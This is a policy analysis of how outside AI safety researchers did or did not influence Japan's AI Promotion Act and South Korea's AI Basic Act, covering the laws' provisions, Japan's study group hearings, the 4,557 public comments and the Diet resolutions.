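# How AI safety researchers outside government have reached policymakers under the AI laws of Japan and South Korea

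## The two laws and how outside influence on them can be judged

Japan and South Korea each have a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Japan's parliament, the Diet, approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Both governments wrote their laws mainly to strengthen their national AI industries. The main difference is that South Korea's Act imposes legal duties on companies for some kinds of AI, backed by small fines, while Japan's Act contains no penalties.

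Officials and legislators wrote these texts, but professors, trade associations, human rights lawyers, artists, and researchers who think advanced AI could cause harm on a mass scale also had an interest in them. It is hard to establish whether those researchers changed anything, because a ministry can consult an expert and then publish exactly what it had already planned. Judging their influence requires knowing what the laws contain and who else wanted them changed.

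### Japan's AI Promotion Act

In its English summary of the Act, Japan's Cabinet Office said a new law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because many citizens were worried about the technology. The first reason takes up far more of the text. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), links the law to a 2024 government white paper that aimed to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". Stanford University's AI Index had ranked Japan only twelfth for private investment in AI.

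In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), Article 3 aims to keep the ability to develop AI inside Japan and to make Japanese AI industries more competitive abroad, partly for national security. Only one paragraph of the article covers risk. It lists crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other damage to citizens' daily lives and rights, and calls for transparency and "other necessary measures" in response. The Act does not mention weapons or loss of human control.

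The Act's main step was to create the AI Strategy Headquarters, a body within the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and the other ministers are the remaining members. The Act reserves no seats for scientists, companies or campaigners. Article 25 allows the Headquarters to ask public bodies for documents and opinions, and to ask anyone else for help where it finds this "particularly necessary". Outside experts therefore take part by invitation. The Act does not mention the expert panel that now advises the Headquarters.

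The Headquarters drafts the Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI, and the prime minister takes the draft to the cabinet for a decision. Article 18 sets the contents of the plan in very general terms: basic policy, the measures the government should take, and whatever else those measures need. The cabinet can amend the plan by the same procedure, without a vote in the Diet. People who failed to get a concern into the statute can still try to get it into the plan, where it is easier for the government to accept.

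Article 7 sets out the only duty for businesses. FPF describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a non-binding formula common in Japanese legislation. In the official translation, however, "endeavor" applies to becoming more efficient and creating new industries, while businesses "must cooperate" with government measures. The translation is the better guide to the wording, but the difference matters little in practice as long as companies face no consequences for refusing.

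Under Article 16, the state collects information on AI trends, analyses cases in which misuse of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and on that basis gives guidance and advice to developers, users and others. According to FPF, Japanese news outlets expected the government to publish the names of companies in serious cases. That might well hurt companies in a business culture that prizes reputation, though the Act doesn't explicitly provide for it. Article 16 is better suited to harms that have already happened, such as a leak of someone's data, because officials have a case to analyse. A researcher who fears what a model might do next year has to rely on the broader power to conduct "other research and studies".

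Supplementary Article 2 requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it finds this necessary. The clause sets no deadline and does not specify what the review must cover. Still, it gave later reformers a legal basis for proposing changes, and by 2026 the government was planning a revision that would include penalties.

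### South Korea's AI Basic Act

English-language writers also call this law the AI Framework Act, since the Korean title can be translated either way. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes it as the first statute anywhere to combine a national AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation. The purpose clause reflects that mixture, with the aims of protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness, in the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

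The Korean law has more articles on promoting AI than on companies' duties, according to the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026). The chapter on developing technology and industry has seventeen articles, counting later insertions, while companies' duties take up six, Articles 31 to 36. The promotion articles cover training data, start-ups, small firms, skilled workers, industrial clusters, data centres and expansion overseas. ITIF puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, more than three times the previous year's 3.3 trillion.

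A national committee under South Korea's president is responsible for AI strategy and approves a master plan that the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) prepares every three years. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Assembly renamed the committee and expanded its membership and mandate in an amendment of 31 December 2025. Article 12 provides for an AI safety institute (AISI) under MSIT to analyse risks and develop evaluation methods.

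The regulation applies to three areas.

Article 31 sets transparency rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Providers must tell users beforehand that a product relies on generative AI and must mark its output as AI-made. If the output could be mistaken for real, as with deepfakes, the notice must be clearly recognisable to users. Providers must also give advance notice for high-impact AI.

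High-performance AI is the area closest to the concerns of catastrophic-risk researchers. Article 32 applies to models above a threshold of training computation. The government's enforcement decree later set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and added further criteria. Developers of such models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle, keep a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. In *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the lawyer Andrew Eichen lists examples of such incidents, from harmful outputs and exposure of personal data to major malfunctions and "loss of control".

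To count as high-impact AI, a system of any size must be used in a listed field and be capable of seriously affecting life, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's translation lists energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, transport, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add fields by decree. According to Eichen, MSIT's guidelines generally exclude systems whose output is reviewed by a person with real authority before that person makes the final decision, though other tests apply in some sectors, such as medical devices.

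The duties for high-impact AI run through three articles:

- Article 33: a company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and may ask MSIT to confirm the answer.
- Article 34: it must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as the technology allows, measures to protect users, human oversight, and records of all this.
- Article 35: it should try to assess the effects on fundamental rights before offering the system.

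The Article 35 assessment is voluntary, but FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out that public agencies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have gone through one.

Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, about $21,000. Under the European Union's AI Act, by FPF's figures, they run from €7.5 million to €35 million, or from 1 to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Accounts differ on what triggers a Korean fine. Jie's Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that companies are fined only if they ignore a corrective order. FPF lists two more grounds, failing to give users the required notice and failing to appoint a local representative where a foreign company needs one. The law firm Cooley's guide *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists both. On all these accounts, a developer that neglects the risk work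 in Article 32 can be fined for it only if MSIT orders it to comply and then finds that it disobeyed.

MSIT can also inspect companies and, according to Cooley, suspend a service that threatens safety. But for the first year at least, it is using these powers sparingly. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, describes a grace period in which MSIT generally holds off on investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

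### Catastrophic risk and the groups outside government

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, either because people misuse a system, for instance to attack computer networks or to build biological or chemical weapons, or because a system acts in ways that nobody can control. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen poses this kind of risk, even if it scores well on bias and privacy. The term does not cover a hiring program that unfairly rejects thousands of women, although the program does real damage.

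The word "safety" makes this distinction harder to see. In South Korea's Act it covers everything from faulty medical software to the frontier models of Article 32. Even the nuclear entry in the high-impact list concerns AI that operators use to manage nuclear materials and facilities. Helping somebody plan an attack on a reactor would not make a general chatbot high-impact AI. The appearance of "safety" in a new draft is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that anyone in government had come to worry about catastrophe. A passage on mass-casualty misuse or loss of control, or a duty that depends on what a model can do, would be better evidence.

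The phrase "civil society" has a similar problem, because it can cover nearly everyone who is neither an official nor a politician, including people who want opposite things. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that in November 2025 civil society groups called the regulation in South Korea's draft decree "virtually non-existent", while people in industry said it would damage competitiveness.

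Nongovernmental safety experts are researchers or organisations outside both the state and the AI companies who work on severe harm from advanced AI. They typically ask for tests for dangerous abilities, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. They are easily confused with academic lawyers and ethicists, who may sit on the same panels and hold the same kind of university post. For example, in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, recalls that MSIT's leadership asked for expert advice in 2021, just after the European Commission had proposed its AI Act. He advised against copying the Act because one set of rules for every sector would produce mismatched duties and clash with existing regulation. Park gave this advice as an expert from outside the ministry, but it did not concern catastrophic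 harm.

Rights groups are better organised, at least in South Korea. Park names four that led the campaign over the Act: the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted rules on the European model, including bans on some uses of AI. A report from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2025) illustrates their everyday concerns in a chapter on welfare fraud detection, AI health monitoring of older people, and whether the people monitored have properly consented. South Korea's National Human Rights Commission often sided with these groups, but it is a state body, and its recommendations have an official standing that a campaign letter lacks.

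Consumer bodies represent buyers and care about misleading products, complaints and compensation. Copyright matters a great deal to creators' groups, because the work of the writers, artists and performers they represent may be used as training data. Either kind of group might support a transparency rule that a safety researcher also likes, but for its own reasons.

Industry associations represent the companies that have to obey the rules. On South Korea's draft decree, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) asked MSIT to separate the duties of developers from those of businesses that build AI into their own services, and to count only the final recipient of a product as a "user". Think tanks are harder to classify, and what an organisation asks for is a more reliable guide than what it calls itself. ITIF is neither a ministry nor an AI vendor, and its central concern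 is competitiveness. It wants South Korea's safety institute to test models after release and publish the results. It also wants the National Assembly to remove the computation threshold from Article 32 because it considers the threshold a poor predictor of risk.

Park's survey of the key players in Seoul has headings for the ministry, the Assembly's science committee, activist organisations together with the Human Rights Commission, industry, and academia, but none for catastrophic-risk researchers. These researchers may have been barely involved, or Park, a scholar whose own disputes concerned overlapping regulation, may have had little reason to look for them.

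### What would prove influence

Strictly defined, influence is a documented request from an outside expert, followed by a matching change in an official text that other causes do not explain better. Much of what people cite as influence does not meet this definition. A seat on a panel shows that officials wanted the expert's input or wanted to be seen with them. Membership lists and minutes can establish that an expert sat on a panel or spoke at a hearing, but they cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

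A recorded request is better evidence because its date and content are known, so a reader can compare the drafts from before and after it. The evidence is stronger when the change closely matches the request. If an expert asks for "more attention to safety" and the next draft has a new sentence about safety, the two may be unconnected. Coincidence is less plausible if she asks for a particular test on a particular class of model and the next draft contains that test for that class.

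Even a close match between a proposal and the law can have another cause. Officials may have already decided on the change, or a more powerful group may have asked for the same thing. Park gives several such explanations for South Korea. He attributes MSIT's choice of a single law for all sectors partly to its wish for more authority over a new technology. He says that a failed Canadian bill strongly influenced the Korean legislation, including the term "high-impact AI". He also reports that the government weighed the views of large American technology firms carefully, with the military alliance and possible trade disputes in mind.

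In an invented example, a biosecurity researcher sits on a ministry's twelve-member panel. In March she submits a paper asking that developers report any dangerous failure within five days. In June the ministry publishes a draft with a five-day reporting rule, and her institute announces a success. But the ministry's slides from January already contain the rule, with a note that officials took it from a foreign law. Her paper may have reassured the officials, but it was not the source of the rule. With the same seat and submission, she would deserve the credit if the January slides had no reporting rule, no foreign law or other submission contained one, and the ministry's published response to comments cited her paper as the reason for adding it.

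The test will miss some real influence. A private conversation with a legislator may leave no record, and an expert who talks officials out of a bad idea before they publish it leaves no change in the text. A looser standard could overstate influence, because people who helped make a law tend to remember their own part best. Park writes that a subcommittee he chaired at the Korean Association for AI and Law produced the prototype for an item in the government's AI action plan. He discloses his research funding from MSIT and his role in a division of the presidential council that issued the plan. His claim may well be right. Checking it would mean comparing the subcommittee's prototype with the final item, then assessing how much of his influence came from the prototype and how much from his role on the council.

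## Japan's study group and public consultation of 2024–25

Japan's AI Promotion Act grew out of the work of a fourteen-member panel, the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会). The government created the panel in July 2024 under the AI Strategy Council, an older group of outside advisers, and asked it how Japan should govern AI and whether it needed a new law. The panel met seven times between 2 August 2024 and 4 February 2025. It heard from fifteen companies, experts and public bodies, opened a draft report to public comment, and published a final version in which it called for legislation.

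The secretariat published minutes, both versions of the report, and a digest of the public comments with official replies. The minutes identify invited speakers but usually not the members who made particular remarks, which is the main gap in this record.

### Who had a seat

The study group's *List of Members* gives each person's post. Grouped by affiliation, the panel looked like this:

| Affiliation | Members |
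|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | Ryutaro Okada (Japan Deep Learning Association), Koichiro Okamoto (Software Association of Japan), Miho Naganuma (the business federation Keidanren, and NEC), Yuri Nakao (Fujitsu), Mihoko Matsubara (NTT) |
| Law | Naoto Ikegai (Hitotsubashi University), Keiji Tonomura and Shinnosuke Fukuoka (law firms) |
| Engineering and informatics faculties | Yutaka Matsuo (University of Tokyo, chair), Susumu Hirano (Chuo University) |
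| Research on ethical and social issues | Fumiko Kudo (Osaka University) |
| International AI cooperation | Yuko Harayama (Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, GPAI) |
| Consumer body | Yuka Kakinuma (a national association of consumer counsellors) |
| State safety institute | Akiko Murakami (head of Japan's AISI, deputy chair) |

Five members came from business, more than from any other group. None came from an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk. The two members closest to that subject were Murakami, whose institute develops methods for evaluating AI safety but belongs to the state, and Matsubara, a cybersecurity strategist whose employer later testified to the panel about its own use of AI. The members of the parent council who attended were also academics, lawyers and executives.

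Some members brought up severe risks, but the panel had no independent safety researcher to keep pressing the subject. It also had no one representing writers, artists and other rights holders, which many members of the public later complained about.

### Severe risks at the first meeting

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the opening session on 2 August and set four principles. The rules should balance innovation against risk, adapt to fast technical change and fit with those of other countries, and the government should buy and use AI properly. After the forty-minute formal session, members continued the discussion without the ministers, and their remarks take up several pages of the AI Strategy Council and study group's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2024).

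Members repeatedly raised severe risks. One warned that criminal or antisocial groups could do great harm with unrestricted advanced AI, and wanted limits where they were really needed. Another said that cyberattacks were already under way, and that in May 2024 police had arrested a young person with no IT background on suspicion of using generative AI to make ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. A member who otherwise favoured minimal regulation made an exception for autonomous weapons.

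The most specific suggestion concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. One member said that because nobody can predict the risks of AGI, legislators could give the law an expiry date or a review clause, like the one in Japan's personal information law, which is reviewed every three years. The same member saw national security and cybersecurity as a realistic focus for any new measures, but warned that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan.

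There is little evidence that the remark about AGI led to the Act's open-ended review clause, which does not mention AGI. At the same meeting, another member asked for a review every few years because technology and markets change quickly, and Kishida made flexibility one of his principles. Even if the AGI remark did help, it came from a member the government had chosen, and nobody on the member list fits the description of a nongovernmental safety expert.

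Two members made suggestions that safety researchers would recognise. One wanted developers of AI models to report regularly on how they managed risk, and to report serious incidents. The other thought the state needed legal power to demand information, at least from developers of general-purpose AI. This member had explained Japan's voluntary AI guidelines to foreign companies and found that they moved on to other topics once they learned there was no penalty. The panel eventually recommended a softer approach than either, in which the government would investigate serious incidents itself and the law would let it ask companies for information and cooperation.

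### The three hearings

The panel took evidence on three days:

- **23 August 2024:** Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo; the education company Benesse; the city of Kobe; the research network AI Japan; and the lawyer Takayuki Matsuo.
- **10 September 2024:** the AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks; Yamato Transport, a delivery company; and the Japanese committee for an international working group on AI standards.
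- **12 September 2024:** Google, Microsoft, Meta and NTT; the bank group Sumitomo Mitsui; and Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University.

Nine of the fifteen were companies. None was a consumer, human rights or creators' group, or an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk. The panel's *Interim Report (Draft)* includes two examples from the August hearing, both about everyday use: Benesse's AI helper for children's school research projects, and a Kobe ordinance on the safe and effective use of AI.

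The September hearings dealt more directly with powerful models. According to the study group's minutes of 10 September 2024, ABEJA's lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because risk depends on what people use a system for. He thought special rules for large generative models would hold back innovation, and said there was no agreement on what such rules should require. A member asked whether developers of general-purpose AI should at least disclose their red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Furukawa replied that "safety" covered too much and that testers had no common method, so nobody could compare the results. He added that the know-how belonged to OpenAI and other large companies, and that smaller ones could not match it.

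Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks gave two reasons not to regulate frontier models, the most capable ones. First, he said, a model's size is a poor guide because the quality of its training data matters more and more. Second, he said that rules for frontier models exist largely for national security, and that a foreign company was unlikely to give Japan security-related information even if Japanese law required it. The second objection is a serious practical one, because foreign companies supplied most of the generative AI in use in Japan. It is also a reason to coordinate with other governments, which Fujimura did not discuss.

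His third claim was weaker. He argued that the market would eliminate unethical AI because developers and their customers both fear for their reputations. That fear may keep a bank from choosing an unethical chatbot, but it is much less likely to deter someone looking for help with a cyberattack.

At the end of that hearing, a participant said they hoped the panel would go on to discuss how ordinary people and other countries saw the matter. Two days later, the panel heard from three large American companies, NTT, a bank and a professor.

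The study group's minutes of 12 September (2024) contain the most demanding proposal for frontier models at any of the September hearings, and it came from a company that sells them. Haruki Kojima of Microsoft said that governments needed to monitor and manage very high-risk models. His scheme had three parts:

- Developers of such models would have to notify the government.
- The operators of the computing infrastructure would need a licence, and would check that developers had sent their notices.
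- For the time being, the amount of computation used in training would decide which models counted. An infrastructure operator can measure this without looking inside the model.

Kojima conceded that smaller models might one day make computation a worse measure. He modelled the scheme on a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

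Google and Meta were less keen. When a member asked about regulating AI far more intelligent than people, Google's Eunice Huang answered that research was at an early stage and that nobody agreed on what would count as AGI. She thought the first step was to study what models could do. Meta's representative argued that vague anxiety and speculation should not hold back AI, and that releasing models openly lets many people look for weaknesses and fix them.

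Sudo made the clearest call to prepare for AGI, saying that other governments were already planning for it in detail and that Japan should do the same. A member asked whether AGI was still fantasy or something to deal with now. Sudo doubted that generative AI would lead to AGI by itself, since it still made things up, but he thought Japan had to start preparing because the European Union and international bodies were already discussing the question. He was an outside expert raising a severe risk directly with the panel, although he appears in the minutes as a scholar of AI governance in general and proposed no particular rule.

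NTT and Sumitomo Mitsui wanted to start from recorded cases of harm. NTT's representative proposed starting with voluntary guidelines, collecting examples of damage, and turning the guidelines into law only where the examples showed a need. Several panel members liked this approach, though one said that collecting the cases would be the hardest part. Like the case analysis in Article 16 of the Act, the approach is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because the first clear case might be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

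### What the draft contained

After the hearings, the study group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed the draft from 8.30 to 9.30 a.m., according to the minutes of its fifth meeting (2024). Its joint meeting with the council began half an hour later at the prime minister's office. There Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida, told the government to present legislation promptly, The Japan Times (2024) reported. When the public consultation opened the next day, people could still comment on the shape of the law, but the prime minister had already ordered that there be one.

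Severe risks came up in several places in the draft. Its introduction mentioned the possible use of AI in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A table listed fourteen risks, along with any Japanese laws that already dealt with them. It listed the criminal code for computer viruses, and defamation and child pornography law, among others, for deepfakes. For two risks, the entry under "main laws" was "none". One was harm from a person's relationship with an AI system, such as a suicide after obsessive conversations with a chatbot. The other was AGI that people could no longer control.

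Section III.3 of the draft was the main place for risks to life, "systemic risk" and national security. It took up less than a page:

- Ministries would go on handling medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services under existing law. If new risks appeared that those laws could not handle, the government would consider changing them or making new ones.
- Many AI systems might one day be linked together and support whole parts of society. If they behaved unexpectedly the disruption could be wide, and the government would need to deal with this appropriately.
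- On weapons and cyberattacks, the ministries concerned would consider what further action was necessary.

The draft named the main catastrophic risks but proposed no new duty for any of them. It used "systemic risk" to mean a failure that spreads from one system to others, whereas the EU's AI Act applies the term to the most powerful general-purpose models. The draft did not adopt Microsoft's notification duty or its threshold. The panel wrote that a model's capability no longer depended on its size, and that the government should study which factors to consider when setting thresholds. Preferred Networks had argued something similar, though others may have made the same point.

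### What 4,557 comments were about

The consultation ran for four weeks, from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. According to the AI Strategy Council and study group's *Results of the Call for Opinions on the Interim Report (Draft)* (2025), it drew 4,557 comments. Individuals sent 93 per cent of them: 4,217 comments from 1,868 people. The other 340 came from 38 organisations. The secretariat counted the comments by the section of the draft they addressed, and these are some of the results:

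| Section of the draft | Comments from individuals | Comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws and voluntary guidance | 975 | 41 |
| Introduction | 485 | 30 |
| Main parties involved in AI | 456 | 23 |
| Responding to risk | 293 | 25 |
| Transparency and proper conduct across the AI life cycle | 250 | 46 |
| Life and safety, systemic risk, national security | 48 | 7 |
| Whole draft | 4,217 | 340 |

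Only 55 comments, or 1.2 per cent, addressed the section on the most severe risks.

Most people wrote about harms they could already see. By the secretariat's account, individuals were mainly concerned with copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation. They complained that companies trained AI on creative work without permission and that the results imitated it. They wanted companies to disclose their training data, and wanted watermarks or similar rules to limit AI-generated defamation and child sexual abuse images. Some of these concerns turned up in unexpected sections, such as "main parties", where individuals and NAFCA, an association for Japanese animation, asked the panel to recognise the people who supply training data as well as developers, providers and users.

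Many of the comments from organisations were instead about limiting the burden of government investigations and of certification by outside bodies. Microsoft, which had called for a notification duty in September, now asked that any duty to report accidents cover only confirmed ones, not potential accidents or near misses. The two positions are compatible, but safety researchers would particularly want to learn about near misses.

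The draft probably also kept the number low, because Section III.3 contained no proposal to support or attack and left weapons and cyberattacks to other ministries. This cannot be the whole explanation, since other parts of the government were also handling copyright, and a great many people still wrote about it.

The figure of 55 is only a rough measure of interest in catastrophic risk. The secretariat sorted comments by section rather than by subject, so a comment about AGI could land elsewhere, and at least one did. On the other hand, many of the 55 may have had little to do with catastrophe. The secretariat published five of them in edited form:

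- Meta wanted a scientific definition of systemic risk, so that groundless fears would not obstruct AI.
- An individual pointed out the clash with the EU's use of the same term.
- Hitachi asked which essential services the section covered.
- The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, agreed that existing law should come first.
- Another individual worried about foreign disinformation in a national emergency.

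None of the five opinions was about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, and each received a reply that only noted the opinion.

The list of 38 organisations includes no nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk. Most were companies or business associations, from Google, Amazon and SoftBank to small start-ups. Six represented creative industries or news publishers: NAFCA, the newspaper publishers' association, the recording industry association, the music rights society JASRAC, a film copyright body and Universal Music. The closest to safety organisations were the AI Governance Association, which mostly raised questions about wording and burdens on business, and NICT, a national research institute for communications technology. The consumer counsellors' association also took part, although one of its officials already sat on the panel. Safety researchers may still have written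 in as private citizens, because the secretariat classed respondents as individuals unless it could identify them as organisations.

### Four requests and what became of them

The secretariat usually replied that it took note of an opinion and expected it to serve as a reference in future policymaking. In about eighteen replies, it promised to revise the text. Many of these revisions concerned details such as the name of a treaty, an out-of-date reference or an unclear phrase. Microsoft, for example, pointed out that the American executive order of 2023, on which it had modelled its own September proposal, was no longer in force after 20 January 2025, and the panel updated its account.

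Four of the more substantial requests show how little the official replies reveal about who got what they wanted.

JEITA, the association of Japan's electronics and IT industries, agreed that existing law should come first. It wrote that any new system the government considered should concentrate on the two risks in the table for which the panel had found no law, including AGI beyond human control. No other published comment refers to loss of control so directly. JEITA seems to have wanted to keep any new law narrow, since elsewhere it asked for clear requirements that start-ups and small firms could meet. The secretariat noted the comment, and the table's entry for AGI remained "none".

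A private individual had more success with the other risk that had no law listed in the table, harmful relationships with AI. The secretariat accepted this person's suggestion to add the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, which left AGI as the only one of the fourteen risks with no law listed.

NICT explained that safety researchers sometimes have to build unsafe AI on purpose or try to break through a model's safeguards. It asked the government to define the scope of any regulation so that this work could continue. It also wanted protection for researchers who take apart commercial models and publish the weaknesses they find, provided they first tell the company and wait for a fix. This would have directly benefited independent evaluators. One company argued instead that AI safety research should get no special exemption from the law.

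The secretariat noted both views. The draft's sentence calling for study of whether and how rules should apply to legitimate safety research is unchanged in the final version, so NICT gained nothing on this point. The panel did accept NICT's suggestion to describe GPAI's work more fully.

Many individuals argued that guidelines and voluntary efforts were not enough, and asked for laws with penalties against deepfake pornography, harassment of artists and other abuse. In response, the secretariat promised a revision. It added examples of what future government guidelines might include, such as measures by developers to reduce inappropriate output. It also added three criminal cases involving AI to show that existing law already worked against such crimes: a celebrity's face placed on pornography, a computer virus, and a fraud that used an invented woman. The panel recommended no penalties.

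The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business federation, warned that penalties could discourage research and innovation, and thought that duties written into law would be effective enough without them. The secretariat only noted this comment. The Act passed without penalties, as JANE wanted, but the consultation cannot explain that result because the draft already contained the argument that naming companies' duties in a law could influence their behaviour even without "regulation". The panel changed that word to "penalties" when the AI Governance Association asked for something clearer.

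Comparing the texts is a more reliable way to judge influence than counting replies, which would suggest that the individuals succeeded and JANE failed, but it can also mislead. JEITA suggested that the goal of making Japan an easy country for AI "research, development and implementation" should also refer to business use. The secretariat only noted the idea, but the final report describes the goal as making Japan the easiest country in which to "develop and use" AI. That wording may not have come from JEITA, because the communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, had used almost the same phrase in his written statement in August, which is among the papers from the first meeting.

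Creators and publishers may have come closest to a real change. The newspaper association wanted a duty to disclose training data, and the recording industry association wanted mandatory labels on AI-made content. In the final report, the panel added that government guidelines should consider support for appropriate transparency about training data. It also added that some other countries require labels or notices, and that Japan should watch what they do. Neither addition imposes the duties the groups wanted. The secretariat described the passage on training data as an example from the Hiroshima Process, a set of G7 principles for AI Japan had helped to create in 2023. Public pressure may explain the timing of that passage, but its content came from an agreement the government had already signed.

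### Severe risk in the final report

The *Interim Report* (2025) kept the draft's warning about weapons and cyberattacks word for word, along with its doubts about using training computation as a threshold. The description of the panel's remit changed slightly, from saying that the security ministries needed to examine AI and national security separately to saying that they were already doing so. The secretariat's list of main revisions has no entry for section III.3. The panel's official English *Overviews of Interim Report* mentions future risks in a note, which states that legal systems "should continue to be reviewed" once the proposed measures are in place.

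The attention given to catastrophic risk therefore changed little between December and February. The larger change had come earlier, between the hearings and the draft. In September the panel had discussed a notification duty for the most dangerous models and been urged to plan for AGI. By December, all that remained of these ideas was an entry of "none" in a table and a promise of further study. The surviving references to weapons and AGI cannot be credited to a nongovernmental safety expert either. Panel members had raised AGI at their first meeting, before they heard from anyone outside, and no organisation working mainly on catastrophic risk appears among the fifteen parties or the 38 organisations.

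The last meeting, on 4 February 2025, lasted half an hour. The secretariat told members that its revisions did not change the substance of the report, according to the AI Strategy Council and study group's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2025). Most members praised the balance between innovation and risk. One argued more strongly for regulation, saying that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh innovation in the short term. Another suggested independent audits of the government's new AI headquarters wherever trade secrets or national security prevented it from explaining its decisions in public. Nobody objected to the text. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, then said that the government would aim to submit an AI bill during the current session of the Diet.

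## Japan's law in the Diet and its first Basic Plan

The Diet passed Japan's AI law less than four months after the study group's last meeting. The lower house's Cabinet Committee approved the bill on 18 April 2025, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Komeito, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin no Kai voted for it, and the Communists and Reiwa voted against. Before the vote, the Communist legislator Tetsuya Shiokawa called for a ban on military uses of AI, which the Act does not contain. The upper house passed the bill on 28 May, The Japan News (2025) reported in *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*.

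### What the two committees asked for

In each house, the committee handling the bill also adopted a supplementary resolution listing what it wanted the government to do when applying the law. These resolutions are not part of the Act and are not legally binding, but they carry political weight because ministers customarily promise to respect them and legislators can bring them up in later questioning.

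The lower house committee's resolution, officially dated 24 April, has 15 points. The upper house committee's resolution of 27 May has 20. These are the points closest to severe risk and outside advice:

| Subject | Lower house | Upper house |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Promote research on it | The same |
| New risks that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle | Consider regulation, stricter where the risk is greater | The same |
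| Companies that ignore official guidance | Consider effective measures where serious risks may arise | Consider effective measures, with foreign companies also in mind and no restriction to serious risks |
| Accidents | No request | Build a system for quickly detecting accidents and possible accidents |
| Expert panel | Set one up soon, with varied members, including people who know AI's ethical, legal and social issues | The same |

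Alignment is a central term in research on catastrophic risk, where researchers worry that an advanced system might pursue goals its makers never intended. In the first point of their resolutions, both committees asked for research on alignment, which they defined as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. That definition is broad enough to cover teaching a chatbot not to insult people, and the request places no duty on any company. Neither resolution mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though the upper house committee's resolution does mention sunlight and waste-heat problems for people who live near data centres.

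Neither resolution gives a source for any of its points, so the alignment clause cannot count as a case of influence, though a safety expert may have suggested it to a legislator.

The points on regulation and on uncooperative companies mattered more, because later reformers could cite them. But the committees wanted the government to consider regulation only once a new risk had become apparent. Both committees also told the government to avoid placing heavy burdens on companies and to weigh the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

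### The new expert panel

The government soon set up the advisory body that the committees had asked for. The AI strategy expert panel first met on 19 September 2025, and its minutes list sixteen members. They fall into three groups:

- **From the study group:** Yutaka Matsuo, whom the members elected chair, Naoto Ikegai, Miho Naganuma, Yuko Harayama, Shinnosuke Fukuoka and Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI.
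- **From the older AI Strategy Council:** Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo, the lawyer Jun Okada, the information researcher Shinichi Yamaguchi, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, an agency for writers and manga artists.
- **Other members:** Ren Ito of the AI developer Sakana AI, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY.

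No safety expert from outside government gained a seat, though Murakami kept hers. Ito and Yosuke Okada came from AI companies. Ema knows the ethical and social issues they had named, so the government could fairly say it had met the committees' request.

Consumers lost their representative, because the official from the consumer counsellors' association did not carry over. Neither did Mihoko Matsubara, the cybersecurity strategist from NTT. Creators were somewhat better represented than before. At the first meeting, Sadoshima asked for openness about training data and a scheme to pay rights holders, like JASRAC's for music.

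Several members raised risks that day, mostly involving public trust or particular groups of people. Harayama feared irreversible effects on teenagers who grow up with AI. Yamaguchi expected a surge of foreign influence operations in fluent Japanese. Ema wanted an open debate about the military and security parts of the plan, which she said the country had never properly discussed. None of the recorded remarks concerned weapons of mass destruction or AI beyond human control.

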